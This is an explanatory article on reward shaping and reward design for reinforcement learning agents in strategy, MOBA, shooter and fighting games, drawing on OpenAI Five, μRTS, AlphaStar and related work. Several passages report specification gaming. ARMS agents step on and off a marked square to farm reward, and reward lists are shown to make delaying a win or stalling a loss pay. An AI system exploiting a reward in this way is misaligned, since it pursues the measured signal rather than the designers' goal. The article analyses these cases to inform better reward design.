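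The alternative is to compute the potential from what the player knows. Devlin and Kudenko proved their result for games where everything is visible, but expected the same arguments to work for potentials based on observations. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, by Eck, Soh and colleagues, attaches potentials to *belief states*, the probabilities that an agent assigns to the situations it might be in. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the expected potential under the agent's beliefs. If a StarCraft player thinks the enemy army is equally likely to be weak (potential +1) or strong (potential −1), the expected potential is 0. A scout's report moves it to +1 or −1, but the average change is zero, so this kind of shaping neither rewards nor punishes gathering information on average. The agent still has to learn the value of scouting from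 the games it goes on to win.

Time limits are easy to mishandle. Grześ stresses that the potential must be zero wherever a game stops, including when it stops only because time ran out. If a programmer applied the repayment when one side lost its last building but not at SC2LE's 30-minute limit, the tie in the table would be worth +9 and the win 0, and the agent would go back to mining for half an hour. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) analyses the bias that appears when researchers shorten the horizon to save computation.

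A learning algorithm may also cut a game into segments for its own updates, as in SC2LE, where the cuts come after every 40 decisions. The potential Φ should not be subtracted at these cuts, because the game continues. The value estimate for the rest of the game should include the expected later subtraction. If that estimate is accurate, the potentials cancel as they would over a whole game. Early in training it is inaccurate, and the agent's updates then depend on Φ in a way that the theorem doesn't cover.

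The larger limitation is that the theorem compares the returns of policies but doesn't describe how training moves from one to another, and training usually stops before it reaches the best one. With a corrected score reward, the 2017 agents would still have learned to leave their workers mining, but not how to build an army. They might well have ended up just as passive because they had not maximised the corrected reward.

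Common engineering shortcuts can also break the cancellation. Many systems clip rewards to between −1 and +1 to keep training stable. In the table, clipping would reduce a 10-point deduction to 1 point but leave the small gains from mining unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation (rescaling rewards as training proceeds) and replay buffers (which store past experience for reuse) among the features of current systems that affect whether the guarantee holds. Replay buffers can mix intermediate rewards calculated from an old potential with those calculated from a new one.

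Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training. The sum still cancels as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also allows potentials that depend on the whole history of training, so a designer can encourage an agent to seek out unfamiliar situations without making novelty a goal in itself.

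### Learning the payments from rankings

These methods all require the designer to devise a potential. *ARMS* (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems; Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce the intermediate rewards. It alternates between training the agents on the network's current rewards and updating the network. For each update, it draws pairs of recorded stretches of play and adjusts the network so that the stretch with the higher original reward also gets the higher total learned reward. The learned reward replaces the original one in training, whereas potential-based shaping adds to it.

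Abboud and Gal prove that replacing an agent's reward with a new one preserves its best responses if the two rewards rank every pair of possible games identically. If this holds for every agent, whatever fixed policies the others follow, the Nash equilibria also stay the same. Potential-based shaping meets the ranking condition when all games start from the same state, because it shifts every return by the same amount.

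The proof also requires that nothing be left to chance, a condition that matters more for competitive games. Rankings contain no information about how much better one result is than another, which an agent needs to know when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the original reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the learned reward is +1, +0.9 and −1, which ranks the results the same way. An agent can attack, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, or play for a certain tie. Under the original reward, attacking is worth 0.2 and the tie 0, so it should attack. Under the learned reward, attacking is still worth 0.2 but the tie is worth 0.9, so it should play for the tie.

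The same problem arises when opponents randomise, as good opponents often do. Lu and colleagues mention a simple soccer game in which an attacker has to choose its moves at random to get past a defender. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the games where equilibria are most interesting. The guarantee also requires rankings to agree exactly, which a trained network only approximates. In the experiments, the network compared stretches of 16 steps rather than whole games, and judged each step from one agent's own observation and action.

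Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a cooperative task, so the results are little evidence of how it would work between opponents. Groups of 8, 16 or 32 agents moved around a grid of 20 by 20 squares, 30% of it blocked, and each agent received a new destination whenever it reached its current one. A planner marked a route for each agent, and the agent received a reward of 0.01 for every marked square it entered. To make this reward sparse, the researchers gave agents the accumulated total only every 20 steps. They compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone, and with the delayed reward plus a potential based on distance to the destination. That distance ignored blocked squares, so an agent's potential would often have fallen during a necessary detour.

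With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms tested, the average total of the original reward was 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with the distance potential and 2,156 with ARMS. With a longer delay of 30 steps, the totals fell to 763, 905 and 1,800. ARMS had no advantage when the original reward arrived at every step, as expected of a method for filling gaps between rewards.

But those agents hardly ever reached their destinations. At the exploration setting used for these comparisons, the 16 ARMS agents together completed about 0.002 journeys per step, or one every two games of 256 steps. Many had learned to step on and off a marked square repeatedly, which earned the small reward half the time. Walking along the route would have earned it at every step, so oscillating was easy to learn but not optimal under the original reward. The two phases then reinforced this behavior. Agents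 that blocked one another produced repetitive play, the reward network learned from little else, and its rewards gave the agents no incentive to try anything different.

Agents completed more journeys when Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35. The 16 agents then completed about 0.031 journeys per step, or eight in a game, though the results varied widely between runs. With 32 agents, the rate rose from 0.010 to 0.118, close to one journey per agent per game. For 8 agents under the second learning algorithm, it rose only from 0.003 to 0.005. On 50 unfamiliar maps, the ARMS agents trained with more exploration also collided less than the others, with a rate of 2.0 for groups of 16, compared with 2.9 without shaping and 3.0 with the distance potential. The researchers report journey rates only for ARMS, so it is unclear how many more destinations its agents reached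 than agents trained in the other two ways.

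## Weighted rewards for in-game events

Instead of using potentials, many designers of game-playing agents assign a fixed reward to each event that good players try to bring about, such as collecting gold, killing an enemy or destroying a building. Winning is also on the list. The agent gets feedback every few seconds, but it keeps the event rewards when the game ends, so the policy with the highest return may not be the one that wins most often.

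The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, two games to none in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists all of OpenAI Five's rewards.

### The reward list of OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, who becomes stronger by gaining experience and buying items with gold. Weak soldiers called creeps march constantly towards the enemy base, and heroes earn gold by killing them. Towers and barracks guard the way to each team's main building, the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions.

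Team members set the weights at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These are the main ones:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Taking all of the ancient's health | 5 | Whole team |
| Unlocking the strongest creeps | 4 | Whole team |
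| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Whole team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Regaining or losing a full bar of health | +2 or −2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Striking the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | One hero |

Killing a hero has a negative weight because the kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the total would otherwise be too large. The final blow on a creep has a negative weight for the same reason, and its total reward comes to about 0.4.

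The penalty for losing health grows as a hero weakens, because a weakened hero is in more danger. A drop from full health to half reduces the reward by about 0.56, and a drop from half to zero reduces it by about 1.44. For buildings, the agent receives two thirds of the reward as the building loses health and the last third when it falls.

Winning earns a smaller reward than destroying a single barracks. Each side has eleven towers and six barracks, and destroying all of them earns the other team 69.75. Rewards for the ancient's health and the strongest creeps bring the total to 78.75, almost sixteen times the reward for winning. But a team has to destroy some buildings to reach the ancient, and each building can be destroyed only once. The agent can't keep collecting these rewards forever, the way the CoastRunners boat could by circling among reappearing targets. Gold is more like those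 targets, because new creeps keep arriving. A hero that collected 500 gold a minute (an invented figure) would earn 3 points a minute and exceed the reward for winning in less than two minutes.

### Subtraction, rescaling and team spirit

Berner and colleagues made three adjustments to the weighted rewards. The first deals with peaceful gold-gathering by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, their rewards for it cancel out, so a team gains only by collecting more than its opponents. The subtraction also means that a win worth 5 points takes 5 points from each member of the losing team, and it makes the whole reward zero-sum.

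The researchers also reduced event rewards as the game went on. Heroes become so strong that one who struggled to kill a single creep early on can later kill many at a stroke. Without a correction, the late game would produce most of the reward, and training would neglect the opening. Every reward except the one for winning or losing is therefore multiplied by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the start of the game. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and 0.22 after thirty. A barracks that falls at thirty minutes pays 1.3 rather than 6, well below the 5 for a win. It would pay more than a win only in the first four minutes, when no team is strong enough to destroy one.

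The total reward for destroying buildings is still larger than the reward for winning. For example, a team might destroy the outermost towers at ten minutes, the next row at fifteen, the inner towers and all the barracks at twenty-five, and the last two towers and the ancient at thirty. After rescaling, these events are worth about 25 points, five times the reward for winning.

The third adjustment concerns credit within a team. If every hero received only its own rewards, it might chase kills while its teammates needed help. If all five shared everything, each would receive rewards for actions it had no part in, which makes it hard to learn from any of them. Berner and colleagues chose a point between these extremes with a number τ, called *team spirit*. If hero i has earned the reward ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

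rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own rewards, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average of their rewards. OpenAI Five started at 0.3 and finished at 1 because the researchers ultimately wanted heroes to act for the team.

To see how the steps combine, suppose that twenty minutes into a game a hero kills an enemy and gains 300 gold and 300 experience. These amounts are invented, and the example leaves out the health the victim lost beforehand. The killer earns 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience but loses 0.6 for the kill itself, and the victim loses 1.

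| | Killer | Each teammate of the killer | Victim | Each teammate of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the list | +1.80 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Rescaled for 20 minutes (× 0.36) | +0.65 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Enemy average subtracted | +0.72 | +0.07 | −0.49 | −0.13 |
| Team spirit of 0.3 | +0.56 | +0.11 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Team spirit of 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

From the third row on, the ten rewards add up to zero. Team spirit changes how a team divides its reward but not the total. With full team spirit, a team would need about 25 such kills for each hero to earn as much as it gets for winning.

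To test team spirit, the researchers trained agents with different values of τ and compared how quickly they reached set skill levels. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and an agent rated about 8 points above its opponent wins 80% of games. Up to a rating of about 125, the agent with no team spirit learned fastest. At 150 and 175, τ = 0.5 was fastest, which supports starting low and raising τ later. The test covered only early training, though, since the agent that beat OG was rated 254. Berner and colleagues expect a value of 1 to be best at high skill but did not test it.

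### How much the event rewards contributed

The list is only loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, and Berner and colleagues note that shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply. Health comes closest to the required form, because a hero that is hurt and then heals regains roughly the reward it lost. Gold does not have this form, because a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

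In a small-scale experiment, the researchers removed all event rewards and trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for the team's scripted agent. The trained agent needed far more games than one with event rewards and played the opening less well, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Event rewards therefore made learning much faster, but the agent could learn to play without them. The experiment stopped too early to show whether both kinds of reward lead to the same final strength.

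The two agents also discounted the future differently. Berner and colleagues measure discounting by the *horizon*, the length of one time step divided by 1 − γ. The agent with event rewards had a horizon of three minutes, at which a win ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its value, so gold, kills and towers had to guide nearly all of its early play. The agent trained on the result alone needed a horizon of an hour for the opening to matter at all. For OpenAI Five, the researchers lengthened the horizon during training from one minute to fourteen, so the win gradually gained influence although its weight stayed at 5.

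OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, so its rewards were good enough to train a strong player. Early in training, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and it either won quickly or fell behind with no way to recover. Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced how the agent played, but no experiment isolates the effect of any single weight.

### When harvesting or attacking pays better than winning

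μRTS (also written microRTS) is a much smaller strategy game, built for research. Two players harvest resources, put up buildings and produce units on a grid. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, turned it into a training environment that needs only one ordinary machine. They chose these weights by hand, with very little tuning:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | +10, 0 or −10 |
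| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing one worker | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Each valid attack | +1 |
| Producing one combat unit | +4 |

The researchers acknowledge that an agent can earn more reward from these events than from winning. They did not make the reward for winning much larger because, anecdotally, large rewards seemed to make learning worse.

Without discounting, ten harvested resources equal a win. With discounting, the comparison depends on timing. Suppose an agent could win immediately for W points but can also wait, earning r points per step from events, and still win later. A delay of d steps brings in

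r(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

from events. It also reduces the value of the win from W to γᵈW, a loss of W(1 − γᵈ). Both amounts contain the factor 1 − γᵈ, so it drops out of the comparison. Whatever the length of the delay, waiting pays if

r > W(1 − γ)

Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which puts the threshold at 0.1 points per step. If the agent acts once per tick of the game clock, it gains by postponing a win whenever it can harvest more than one resource every ten ticks or produce more than one combat unit every forty. An attack takes five ticks, so a unit that attacks continuously earns 0.2 points per tick, twice the threshold. After fourteen attacks, or about 70 ticks of a training game that could last 2,000, the agent has earned more than an immediate win would have given it, even if it never wins.

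Winning or losing also has little influence during most of the game. A win or loss 500 ticks away adds or subtracts less than 0.07 points, a fraction of the reward for harvesting one resource.

An agent can't collect these rewards indefinitely, because resources run out and the enemy units it attacks die, which brings it closer to winning. Huang and colleagues' best agent learned to win 91% of its games against 13 scripted and search-based opponents. It harvested with two workers, sent others to destroy the enemy base early, and then produced combat units.

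The mismatch between weighted reward and wins also appeared in other runs. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment four times from different random starting points. The four agents usually earned similar totals from the weighted reward, but their records of wins and losses could differ drastically. Agents that used Gridnet, a second way of issuing commands, built more barracks, trained more combat units and harvested more efficiently than agents using the first method. They earned much higher totals but won about equally often. The researchers therefore selected agents for evaluation by their wins and losses rather than by the reward they had trained on.

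By the same formula, OpenAI Five had less reason to delay a win. It would gain from waiting only if it earned more per minute than the reward for a win divided by the horizon, or about 0.36 points at the final horizon of fourteen minutes. Only a lead over the enemy counts, and event rewards shrink with time. Ten minutes into a game, a team that can already win would gain from waiting if it collected about 100 gold a minute more per hero than its opponents. After thirty minutes, the necessary lead is about 275. Destroying the remaining barracks first could still be worth the delay, since each adds 1.3 points at that stage. The matches against OG show little sign of such delays, as they lasted 38 and 21 minutes, both shorter than an average game.

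### Handing over from events to the result

Event rewards are most useful early in training, before an agent has learned how to win. They are most likely to mislead it after that, so a designer can start with them and reduce them during training. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, an agent trained this way. In 2023 it became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the annual microRTS competition.

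RAISocketAI learned from three rewards. One resembled the list of Huang and colleagues, except that units which take longer to build earned more. Another was the outcome reward. The third was the difference between the two sides' units, valued by cost. Goodfriend changed their weights over 300 million training steps:

| Phase | Events | Win or loss | Difference in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 million steps | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
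| Middle 30 million steps | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 60 million steps | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weights changed gradually between phases, over 60 million steps. The outcome was never the only thing rewarded, because the difference in units kept a weight of 0.01.

A single value function that has learned to predict a return made up mostly of harvested resources becomes inaccurate if the designer reduces the reward for harvesting during training. RAISocketAI had three *value heads*, separate outputs of one network that each predict the return from one reward. For each action, the algorithm calculated the difference between each return and its prediction, then combined the three differences using the current weights. Changing the weights therefore does not change what each head has to predict.

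Separate heads also allow separate discount factors. Goodfriend used 0.99 for events and 0.999 for the other two rewards, so the agent could learn from quick feedback on harvesting while still taking a distant win into account.

After this schedule, RAISocketAI won 91% of its games against the opponents that Huang and colleagues had used, but only 20% against CoacAI, the competition's 2020 winner. Goodfriend then fine-tuned the agent, which means training the existing network further for a narrower purpose. In the first round, half of the games were against CoacAI, and the reward weights shifted from the game's outcome towards the difference in units and then back. Later rounds added Mayari, the 2021 winner, as an opponent and based the reward almost entirely on wins and losses. After fine-tuning, the agent won 98% of its games, and about 90% against each of the two champions. Because the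 opponents changed along with the reward, these figures do not show how much the change in reward contributed.

The middle phase of the schedule was apparently unnecessary. Goodfriend left it out when he trained smaller networks for large maps because it had not helped the original agent. To adapt the agent to three unfamiliar maps, he raised the weight of event rewards from 0 to 0.4 and later removed them. On one of these maps, the agent's win rate rose from less than 10% to more than 90%.

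Goodfriend later replaced the event rewards with imitation. A new agent first copied scripted competitors and then trained on wins and losses alone. It won 88% of its games in a benchmark, the same as RAISocketAI, so imitation can give an agent the initial skills it would otherwise learn from event rewards. The exception was the largest map, where games averaged about 3,500 steps and the agent's win rate against Mayari fell from 40% after imitation to 5% after training on wins and losses.

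### Weights that evolve

Another approach is to let a computer search for the weights. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Players enter the enemy base, pick up its flag and carry it home. They can also tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

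The game awards points for thirteen kinds of event. Each agent had its own weights for converting these points into an internal reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained its policy to maximise that reward. A slower process, population-based training, adjusted the weights. Thirty agents played with and against one another, and the system estimated each agent's strength from the matches it won. From time to time, it replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and made small random changes to the copy's reward weights.

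An agent that gets a large reward for picking up the flag and little for bringing it home may learn to grab the flag repeatedly without scoring. It earns a high reward, but its team loses, so a copy of a more successful agent replaces it. Agents learn from the event rewards within each match, and wins determine which sets of reward weights are kept.

The surviving weights changed as the agents improved over 450,000 games. Early agents were rewarded heavily for picking up the enemy flag, which is the first thing a beginner has to learn. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often as the penalty grew. With fixed weights, a designer would have had to choose between values that suit beginners and values that suit skilled players.

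The evolved agents became considerably stronger than good human players. Agents with hand-tuned event rewards levelled off below that standard, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. In Dota 2, by contrast, OpenAI's agent did learn from the result alone, though with far more computing power than most projects have. The evolved agents' advantage over those with hand-tuned rewards is hard to attribute to their rewards alone, because they also had a more complex network and a varied population of teammates and opponents.

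Evolution does not restore the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. It tests the weights against wins, but only the sets that appear in a population of thirty. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the selection as greedy. It favours agents that win now, so it can discard weights that would have led to better play after more training. The designer also still influences the result, since the search can only reweight events for which the game already gives points.

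### Matching the reward to the winner in fighting games

In a fighting game, two characters try to reduce each other's health to zero before time runs out. The final result is closely tied to a quantity that changes throughout the round, so a dense reward seems easy to design. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Princeton, presents FightLadder, a platform for training agents on Street Fighter and similar games. Standard algorithms learned poorly when rewarded only for winning, so Ding introduced this reward:

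r = α[λ × (damage dealt) − (damage received) + bonus]

The number α sets the overall scale, and λ sets how aggressive the agent should be. The bonus at the end rises with the agent's remaining health if it wins and falls with the opponent's remaining health if it loses. Ding used λ = 3 in three of the five supported games and λ = 1 in the other two, because these values worked well in practice.

Ding chose this form to agree with the win rate, so that a policy that beats another also earns more reward on average. In a single round where both fighters start with equal health, the winner has dealt more damage than it received, so it earns more than the loser for any positive λ.

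But training does not compare an agent with its opponent. It compares the agent's return under one policy with its return under another, and there the ordering can fail. Take λ = 3, α = 1, fighters with 100 points of health, and a bonus equal to the winner's remaining health, with a minus sign for the loser. (The size of the bonus is an assumption, since the thesis gives only its direction.)

| Invented round | Damage dealt | Damage received | Agent's reward | Opponent's reward |
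|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious win when time runs out | 10 | 0 | 130 | −110 |
| Narrow defeat in an open fight | 90 | 100 | 160 | 220 |

In both rounds the winner gets a higher reward than the loser. But the agent gets more for losing the open fight than for winning the cautious one, so training would teach it to prefer the defeat. With λ = 1, it gets 110 for the win and −20 for the defeat, so the win is rewarded more, as it should be. The two fighters' rewards then also add up to zero, whereas with λ = 3 both fighters gain reward when they exchange hits.

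## Training on win or loss alone

Ding's reward for fighting games could be higher for a narrow defeat than for a cautious win because it counted damage, which usually but not always goes along with winning. An outcome reward avoids this problem because an agent can increase it only by getting better results. But it is hard to learn from, because the agent receives only one number for a whole game. The 2017 StarCraft agents never learned to win from it. Later agents in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Generals.io did, each with a different kind of help.

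### How a result reaches early decisions

Without discounting, the return from any point in a game is the final result. The value function estimates this return, so it is a forecast of who will win. If the game can't be drawn, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing.

A network can learn this forecast from pieces of games. Berner and colleagues trained a win predictor this way and attached it to OpenAI Five, whose own value function also had to predict event rewards. They split games into segments of about 34 seconds. The target for the last segment of a game was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the target for every other segment was the network's own forecast at the end of that segment. At first the result corrects only the forecasts for the last segment. Those forecasts then correct the ones for the segment before, and so on back to the opening, which is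 about 80 segments in a 45-minute game.

The predictor became fairly accurate. In the first game against OG, its forecast fell when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in close succession and rose when the team killed a key enemy hero. The predictor could use finished games to estimate how much a hero's death matters, so nobody had to specify it.

Training uses changes in the forecast to judge actions. The change over one decision is

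δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the forecast before the decision and V(sₜ₊₁) the forecast after it. At the last decision, the actual result takes the place of V(sₜ₊₁). A common method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the changes from the decision onwards:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum estimates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Training makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and those with a negative estimate less likely. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later changes get.

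The table shows an invented game of five decisions that ends in a win. The third decision was a mistake.

| Decision | Forecast before | Estimate with λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.34 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.48 | +0.9 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.50 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.2 |

With λ = 1, the forecasts between the decision and the result cancel, so each estimate is the result minus the forecast before the decision. The mistake then gets a positive estimate because the agent won anyway. With λ = 0, the mistake gets a negative estimate, but only because the forecasts are right in this case. The estimate depends entirely on the forecasts, which are usually wrong early in training.

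Designers choose values in between. Berner and colleagues used 0.95, and Straka and colleagues used 0.9 for their Generals.io agent. At 0.9, a change in the forecast counts for about a third of its size if it comes ten decisions later, and for half a percent if it comes fifty decisions later. The Generals.io self-play games last about 730 turns, so for most decisions the final result affects training only through the forecasts.

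### The noise that a perfect forecast leaves

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and an action raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. The average return then rises from 0 to 0.02. Because individual results vary far more than that, an agent trained with λ = 1 would need about 2,500 games with that action before the random error in the average fell to 0.02. With a lower λ and a good forecast, the agent can detect the improvement much sooner.

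But some noise remains even if the forecast is exact, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) points out. Its example is matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and the first player wins if the choices match. If the second player chooses at random, heads and tails are equally good for the first, so both have a true advantage of zero. The correct forecast is also zero until the second player acts. With λ = 1, however, the estimated advantage of the first player's choice is +1 or −1, depending entirely on the second player's random choice.

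In a single-agent task, random actions mostly serve exploration and become rarer as training goes on. But in a game with hidden information, a good player has to stay unpredictable, so the randomness and the noise it causes never go away. A lower λ reduces the noise but makes the estimate depend more on the forecast.

Fan and Farina's remedy is to train a network that estimates the value of each available action, not just of the situation. During training, the researchers know the probability with which each player would have chosen every action, so they can average over the possible next actions instead of using the one that happened to occur. If the action values are exact, the noise from later choices disappears. If not, errors in the action values take its place. In mid-sized games, this reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned standard methods. (Exploitability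 is the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the players.)

### Discounting over 20,000 decisions

A discount factor below 1 reduces noise too, because it shrinks the contribution of distant events. For a reward that comes only at the end, the price is high. OpenAI (2018), in an early account of OpenAI Five, reported raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. The agent made 7.5 decisions a second, so the value of a future reward halved every 46 seconds at the lower setting and every five minutes at the higher one. A win worth +1 would count for this much at various distances:

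| Time until the win | Decisions | γ = 0.998 | γ = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 450 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 10 minutes | 4,500 | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| 20 minutes | 9,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.067 |
| 44 minutes (a whole game) | 20,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0025 |

With a discount factor of 0.998, an agent trained only on win or loss would receive almost no reward for playing the opening well. OpenAI Five could still learn the opening because it received rewards for events during the game.

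Even a discount factor of 0.9997 seriously distorts the agent's preferences between early and late results. Suppose that 20 minutes into a game an agent can either force a decisive fight now or play on for another 11,000 decisions. A certain win at the end of the long game is worth 0.037. A fight with a 52% chance of winning and a 48% chance of losing is worth 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. An agent maximizing discounted reward would therefore choose the fight over the certain win.

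A losing agent has the opposite incentive. A certain defeat 11,000 decisions from now has a discounted reward of -0.037, while a fight with a 45% chance of winning has an expected reward of -0.10. To maximize its reward, the agent should refuse the fight and lose slowly, even though it would win almost half of these games by fighting.

Berner and colleagues continued training an already skilled agent with horizons of up to 12 minutes instead of three. The agents with longer horizons won more often against the version they had started from, though the gains became smaller at the longest horizons. These agents also received event rewards, so they depended less on a distant win than an agent trained on the outcome alone.

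AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues used no discounting, which removes both incentives. But a time limit can still give a losing agent a reason to stall. Straka and colleagues stopped training games after 2,048 turns and gave both players a reward of 0, so a player who expected to lose could gain a point by surviving that long.

### Dota duels without event rewards

OpenAI began with one-on-one Dota 2 before it moved on to the team game. According to *More on Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI rewarded its bot for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits (the final blows on creeps). In August 2017 the bot beat several top professionals, including Arteezy by ten games to none. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) assumed that the reward included more than the result. He wrote that training on win or loss alone "would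 be insane", but did not quite rule it out.

OpenAI later trained an agent with a reward only for winning or losing. Training took about ten times as long, and the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best duel bot. Its progress also stalled for a while partway through training, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. One possible reason is that event rewards give credit for small improvements, such as a few more last hits, that rarely change who wins.

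The slower learning is better evidence of the reward's effect than the 20-point difference in rating, because the bot rated 90 was OpenAI's best and had gone through months of improvements to every part of the system. The win-or-loss agent was a single experiment on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics cards, and OpenAI doesn't report whether it would have improved further.

OpenAI also found that an agent could learn a skill without a reward designed for it. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, which moves the fighting to a better place. The duel bot had learned this from a separate reward, but an agent later trained for two-against-two games learned it without that reward.

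### AlphaStar and human play

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's networks by imitation, to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined them on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players before any training on rewards.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers added two things to the match result, both drawn from human games.

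In some games, the agent received a summary of what one human player had built and earned extra reward for staying close to it. Part of this reward depended on the *edit distance* between the agent's first 20 units and buildings and the human's, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Another part compared which units, buildings and upgrades each had made at any point in the game. Each part had a 25% chance of being active and had its own value function. In other games the agent was free to choose its strategy, and it played that way in its matches against people.

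The other addition was a penalty that applied throughout training. It grew as the agent's probabilities for its next action moved away from those of the imitation policy.

Neither addition has the potential-based form, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A build order that wins more often may lose reward because no human plays it. Vinyals and colleagues accepted this because ordinary trial and error was unlikely to discover whole new strategies. They measured how much human data contributed in a simplified setting with one map and one race. In the ratings below, a bot that never acts has 0 points.

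| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in opponent, "very easy" | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, "elite" | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| With human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar's learning method produced an agent weaker than the "very easy" built-in opponent, even after up to ten billion steps of training against itself and its past versions. Starting from imitation did not solve the problem either. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation without the penalty, and the penalty added another 380. The penalty keeps the agent using strategies that don't help at the moment. Without it, the agent can drift away from them and then has little chance of finding them again.

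Two further experiments tested how well the agent learned from the game's result. In both, the researchers trained an agent against a fixed mixture of ten opponents and measured its win rate.

AlphaStar's value function normally received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. In one experiment, removing the opponent's observations reduced the agent's win rate from 82% to 22%. Including them didn't let the agent cheat, because the policy never received them and the value function is not used in matches.

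For example, suppose the agent attacks and loses to a large army hidden in the fog. A forecast based on the agent's own view might have been 0 before the attack, so the defeat gives the attack an estimate of −1. A forecast that includes the hidden army might already have been −0.8, which leaves an estimate of only −0.2. The second estimate is more accurate because most of the bad result came from the opponent's army, not from the decision to attack. If attacking without scouting is a bad idea in general, the agent still learns this from the average result of such attacks.

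The second experiment added parts of the learning algorithm one at a time. The basic version won 49% of its games. A different way of training the value function raised this to 73%, and a rule called the *upgoing policy update* raised it to 82%. The rule evaluates a decision by what actually happened afterwards, up to the first later action that turned out worse than expected. There it uses the forecast from just before that action instead, so a good opening isn't penalized for a blunder ten minutes later.

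### Generals.io with and without shaping

Generals.io is a browser game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called the general, that produces soldiers. A player wins by capturing the other player's general. Players also gain soldiers from the land they hold, and they can use 40 to 50 soldiers to capture a castle that produces more. They see only their own cells and the ones next to them, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has.

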